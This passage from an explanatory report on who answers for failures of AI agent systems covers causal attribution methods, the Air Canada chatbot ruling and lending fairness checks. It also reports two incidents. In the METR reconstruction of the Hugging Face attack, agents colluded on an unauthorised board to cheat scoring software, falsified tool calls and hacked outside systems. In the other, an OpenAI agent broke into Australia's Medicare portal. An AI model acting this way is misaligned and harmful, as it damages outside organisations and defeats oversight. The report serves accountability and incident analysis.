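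Du and Chen's system, Audita, gives each participant a degree of responsibility. It first discards any action whose effect never reached the outcome, such as a refund request that the payment service rejected. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining actions that, if changed together, would have prevented the harm. The degree for each action in that set is

1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of actions in the set and |W| is the number of other actions that have to stay as they were for the test to work. In the case of the two releases, the developer has to change both, so each agent gets ½. In the overpayment, changing either action is enough, so the agent and the checking code each get 1. The degrees are not shares of the blame and needn't add up to 1.

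An omission is harder to find because a log lists only what happened. Suppose a faulty update stops the control point from holding refunds over $100. The log shows a request followed by a payment, with no bad entry between them. Audita adds an item for each action that somebody had a duty to take but didn't, then tests whether taking that action would have prevented the harm. This works only if the shop wrote the duty down beforehand.

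Audita also distinguishes breaking a duty from causing the harm. An employee who approves a refund without looking at the photograph has broken her duty, but if the photograph would have supported the refund, her carelessness did not change the outcome.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of agents solving school mathematics problems. In 138 of 145 failures, both an agent that gave a wrong answer and the agent that combined the answers were causes, so a label with one culprit would have left out one of them. In simulated factory accidents that nobody had caused, language models named a culprit every time, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer, while Audita never named one. When the cause was one party's failure to order a machine to stop, the language models named an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt listed the party that had failed to give the order as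 a candidate.

The comparison is biased towards Audita, because Du and Chen scored every method against the definition of responsibility that Audita calculates. A language model asked for one cause was bound to do badly when a failure had two. All the evidence is simulated, and Audita's advantage depends on being able to rerun the failure. On the static Who&When logs, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 41% of cases and the right step in 32%, about the same as a language model using the methods from 2025.

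The verdict also depends on the duties that the organisation registers. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the facts the same, the party found at fault changed in about 70% of cases. The method tests combinations of candidate causes, so each extra candidate doubles the computing time. In their tests, it could handle about eight candidates in a second.

Benchmarks that allow more than one faulty agent also need careful scoring. On a benchmark that asks for every faulty agent in a conversation, Xu and Gao found that blaming all the agents scored 49% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50%. When they counted only exactly correct lists, blaming all the agents scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 21%.

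### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had begun communicating on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what the agents had done.

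They worked mainly from two records:

| Record | What it contained | What was missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent by other routes; possible deletions or edits |
| About 1,300 transcripts | The actions and written reasoning of individual agents | Parts of most transcripts; exact times of actions; some falsified entries |

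OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts selected this way can show how an attack proceeded, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many agents used the board. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the board and added 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set.

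METR could check the two records against each other. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They estimated from the results that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, though gaps in the transcripts meant they could see only a little over 90%. They also reconstructed the times of individual actions and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

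METR established the outline of the attack with some confidence. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack, which grew out of joint projects to cheat the software that scored the test. METR is more cautious about the motive, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scoring software, not to steal the answers.

METR also couldn't be sure that the records were accurate. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The ones METR found were small, easily recognised experiments, but more thorough tampering might have left no trace. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting a message or editing a log afterwards, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI made the copy of the message board after agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's own systems, which could have given them the access to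 change it.

The investigators also couldn't read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages. One of these agents missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR still considers the AI help necessary, because people could not have covered so much material in the time.

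The investigation identified conditions that contributed to the attack, but no decisive error. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test's designers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its programs. Agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions, because OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in some situations. Solvable tasks, better isolation or different training might each have prevented the attack. Finding out which would have worked would require rerunning an incident in which hundreds of agents influenced one another over several days.

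METR's work did not cover the training that preceded the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

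## Deciding who answers for the outcome

METR reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack without finding a single decisive mistake, but somebody still had to answer for the damage. Finding the exact step that failed doesn't settle who is responsible either. A developer can trace a wrong refund to a badly designed form, but the customer still wants to know who will apologise and pay her back.

### Three kinds of responsibility

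Responsibility for a failure can be causal, organisational or legal. The component whose behaviour led to the failure is causally responsible. The person or team whose job was to get that component right is organisationally responsible, and now has to fix it. The company or person that a court or regulator can order to pay is legally liable.

A form with no field for the customer's condition caused the shop to refund her when she had asked for a spare water tank. The manager who approved the form has organisational responsibility. If the customer lost money, she has a claim against the shop whether or not she knows the form exists.

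### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on an automated system's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was also about a refund. It was a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 (Canadian) and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

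Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

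Rivers reached this decision without learning how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave him no information about it. He could settle legal liability without knowing which component had failed, and Air Canada would presumably have lost whether the chatbot was a single agent or a system of several components.

Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Air Canada argued its case poorly, leaving out the contract terms it relied on. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care to be accurate. A company with good test records might have a better defence, although the ruling doesn't set a standard for how much testing is enough. The chatbot only gave information, and an agent that moves money or enters someone else's computer raises other legal questions.

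Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A shop that can't produce its own record of a disputed refund could lose for the same reason.

### Parts from other suppliers

Suppose the shop rents its model from an AI company, buys its approval software from another supplier and pays refunds through a payment company. Each of these faults leaves a customer without the $200 that the shop owes her:

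| Fault | Causal responsibility | Organisational responsibility | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form omits her remark about damage in transit | The shop's own form | Refunds manager | The shop |
| A new model version misreads clause 12 | The rented model | Engineer who approves model changes | The shop, which may have a claim against the AI company |
| The approval software loses the request | The bought software | Head of customer service, who chose it | The shop, which may have a claim against the supplier |
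| The payment company sends the money to the wrong card | The payment service | Finance manager | The shop, which may have a claim against the payment company |

The legal column is simplified, since the answer depends on the country and the contracts. But the customer bought the machine from the shop, so she would normally pursue the shop in all four cases. The shop also keeps organisational responsibility, because somebody on its staff chose each supplier and has to notice when the product stops working.

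The shop's chance of recovering its money depends largely on the contracts it negotiated before the failure. These should say how much notice a supplier gives of an update, how long it keeps its logs, when it must hand them over and how soon it must report an incident. The supplier's log may be the only evidence of what its component did. Nian and colleagues describe a chain of responsibility that runs from the user through the agent to an add-on, a tool and an outside service. If the agent picked the add-on during the run, the shop may have no contract with whoever wrote it, which can make the money harder to recover.

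He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that a harmed person can get a legal remedy only if she can connect the harmful action to a particular agent, and that agent to a specific person or company. The shop's customer can already connect the agent to the shop, but the owner of a server that an unknown agent has entered may be unable to make either connection.

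He and colleagues describe a national system in China that aims to supply both. A person or company registers each agent, and if a gateway requires accountability, it checks the agent's credentials on every call. One government agency knows who the owner is, and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. To identify an agent's owner, a legal authority has to compel both agencies to disclose what they know. The paper describes the system before its launch and reports no measurements, and some of the team work for organisations involved in running it. He and colleagues concede that identification isn't enough, because somebody could register an agent in the name of a front person who had no real control over it.

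### One owner or several

A component-based design lets the shop give each part to someone who understands it. The finance manager can own the payment code and the head of customer service can own the approvals. It also allows separation of duties, so that nobody can carry out a sensitive transaction alone. If the employee who approves refunds can't change the payment code, and the engineer who maintains that code can't approve refunds, a thief would need both of them to steal money through refunds. Audits can be narrower too, because an auditor checking for duplicate payments can examine the payment code and its log without reading every customer's complaint.

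The drawback is that when many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to find anyone who answers for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, writing about computing in 1996, called this the problem of many hands. In the spare tank case, the owners of the eligibility check, the payment code and the approvals can each show that their part worked, even though the customer still doesn't have her tank. If one person owned a single refund agent, that person would answer for the wrong refund, whatever had caused it.

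Naming an owner makes it clear who answers for the outcome, but this only helps if she has the authority to change the system. If she can't choose the model, change the refund policy or stop payments, she will take the blame for other people's decisions.

Separation of duties depends on who can change the payment code, the $100 limit and the log, not on how many agents there are.

The shop can name one person who answers for every refund from complaint to payment, even if each part has its own owner. It also needs an owner for each handoff, because the customer's condition was lost in one. A fixed sequence of five parts has four handoffs. If any of the five can pass work to any other, there are ten pairs to cover, which is a reason to keep the number of parts small.

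### When every part passes its own check

Different owners usually test their parts of a system separately, and the system can treat a group of customers badly even if every part passes its tests. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) make this argument about lending in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander but don't claim that the bank uses the systems they describe.

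Their mechanism starts with two groups of applicants who are equally likely to repay. One group has long credit histories. The other has short ones, so a lender's estimates for them are more uncertain. Each component scores an applicant as

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

where λ is how cautious the component is. It approves anyone whose score reaches the pass mark. The check on each component is that two applicants with the same score get the same decision, and every component passes it every time.

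Suppose the estimates in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the pass mark is 50, and the uncertainty is 30 points for long histories and 65 for short ones.

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction when λ = 0.2 | 6 points | 13 points |
| Applicants approved | 44% | 37% |
| Deduction when λ = 0.6 | 18 points | 39 points |
| Applicants approved | 32% | 11% |

The gap grows from 7 percentage points to 21 as the component becomes more cautious, although both groups are equally creditworthy. The check always passes because it uses only the score after the deduction.

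De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also simulated 200 such components that responded to the same signal about losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates rose from 5 percentage points to 41, yet no component failed a check. They then added a check on the whole population, which reduced the authority of some components and corrected the rest when the gap passed 5 points. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

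The simulation is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Its components are formulas, not language models, and the researchers programmed the components' caution to rise on average at each step, so a widening gap was built in. The corrective check had immediate access to the true gap, and nobody measured what the corrections would cost a bank. The researchers present the simulation only as an illustration of the mechanism.

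A single agent with the same scoring rule would produce the same gap, so this also isn't really an argument against having many components. The fault is in checking that the procedure is consistent without checking the results.

Dividing a decision can still hide a large gap between groups of customers when each owner's part of the gap is acceptable. Suppose a refund claim must pass three checks, for fraud, damage and eligibility. Each check passes 95% of honest customers who write in English and 90% of those who use a translation tool, which meets the shop's limit of a 5-point difference per check. If the checks' errors are independent, 86% of the first group and 73% of the second get their refunds, a difference of 13 points. If the same customers fail all three checks, the difference stays at 5 points. The shop can tell which is true only by comparing the final results for the two groups.

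To make such a comparison, the shop needs to know which group each customer belongs to, and it may not have that information or want to collect it. The comparison also doesn't show which component to fix, so the shop still needs the separate tests.

A check on the whole can also look for unexpected changes instead of a particular harm. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose comparing the system's current mix of decisions with the expected mix, using

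M₂ = 1 − D / ln 2

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. M₂ is 1 when the mixes are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. In a second simulation, it gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted forbidden decisions. The researchers had designed the drift to appear in permitted decisions first, so this was close to a best case. M₂ would also miss a harm that left the overall mix unchanged, such as refusing one group more often and another less often.

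The paper divides responsibility for acting on these warnings in a way common in banking. The business team that runs the agents answers for customer outcomes, a separate risk team sets limits and challenges the results, internal auditors examine both, and the board remains accountable for the policy. The researchers warn that an organisation could adopt all the documents without putting them into practice. In the shop, the refunds team could run the system, the finance department could set its limits and an outside auditor could test it.

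### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act concentrates its duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring. A retail refund system probably isn't high-risk, but it might include a high-risk part if the shop also let an agent decide who could buy on credit.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it, must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider and its component suppliers must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, can become responsible for the provider's duties.

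An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a guidance framework for AI agents in 2026, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an initiative on agent standards. Neither is legislation. According to De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, both efforts favour monitoring agents while they run, limiting their autonomy, making accountability traceable and keeping people able to oversee them.

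None of these has a provision on whether a company should use one agent or several. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues likewise offer their proposal as one way to produce the evidence that supervisors want, not as a legal requirement.

The rules affect the design indirectly. People can't oversee a payment unless the system pauses before making it, so a human oversight duty favours control points however many agents the system has. US fair-lending law can also apply to the pattern of a lender's decisions, so evidence that every component passed its own test may not be enough. Reviewers also need to stay competent. A credit analyst who hasn't assessed a loan for years may be unable to spot an agent's mistake, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend regular practice on realistic cases.

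### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. Instead, an agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament:

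| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

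Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the breach to 18 June, so it counts one more day between the breach and the email. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The agent caused the breach by finding a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface. The vulnerability in the server and OpenAI's decision to run the model without its usual safeguards also contributed. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays a later OpenAI statement that the model had retrieved some. According to both accounts, the agent didn't access individual patients' records.

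Both OpenAI and the Australian government bore responsibility. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary hearing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Services Australia's staff checked the inbox only once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

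Legal liability is the least settled question. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report, states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't show that the breach was lawful. In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including work on options for an offence of failing to prevent such harm.

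The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", but The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) treats mandatory reporting as decided. The length of the reporting period remains unclear.

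OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 54 of the 83 days before its email. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach could therefore have shortened only the last 29 days. Such a deadline might even discourage companies from looking for breaches, unless the rules also require monitoring. Late detection also puts the evidence at risk. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing records of earlier runs, and if it had deleted those records after 30 days, it might not have found the breach at all.

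OpenAI had some reason to delay a public announcement, since publishing details of an unrepaired vulnerability could help attackers. Its reporting framework, published six days after the email, puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track". But the risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to delay privately warning the organisation that has to make the repair.

Nian and colleagues measure how long it takes to discover a breach of the rules, but they don't make a short delay a condition of auditability. A shop could therefore keep excellent records and still learn of a fault too late. If a faulty refund system wrongly refuses ten customers a day, a 54-day delay affects 540 customers. The shop can shorten the delay by rechecking a random sample of decisions every week and making one named employee responsible for reading complaints on the day they arrive.
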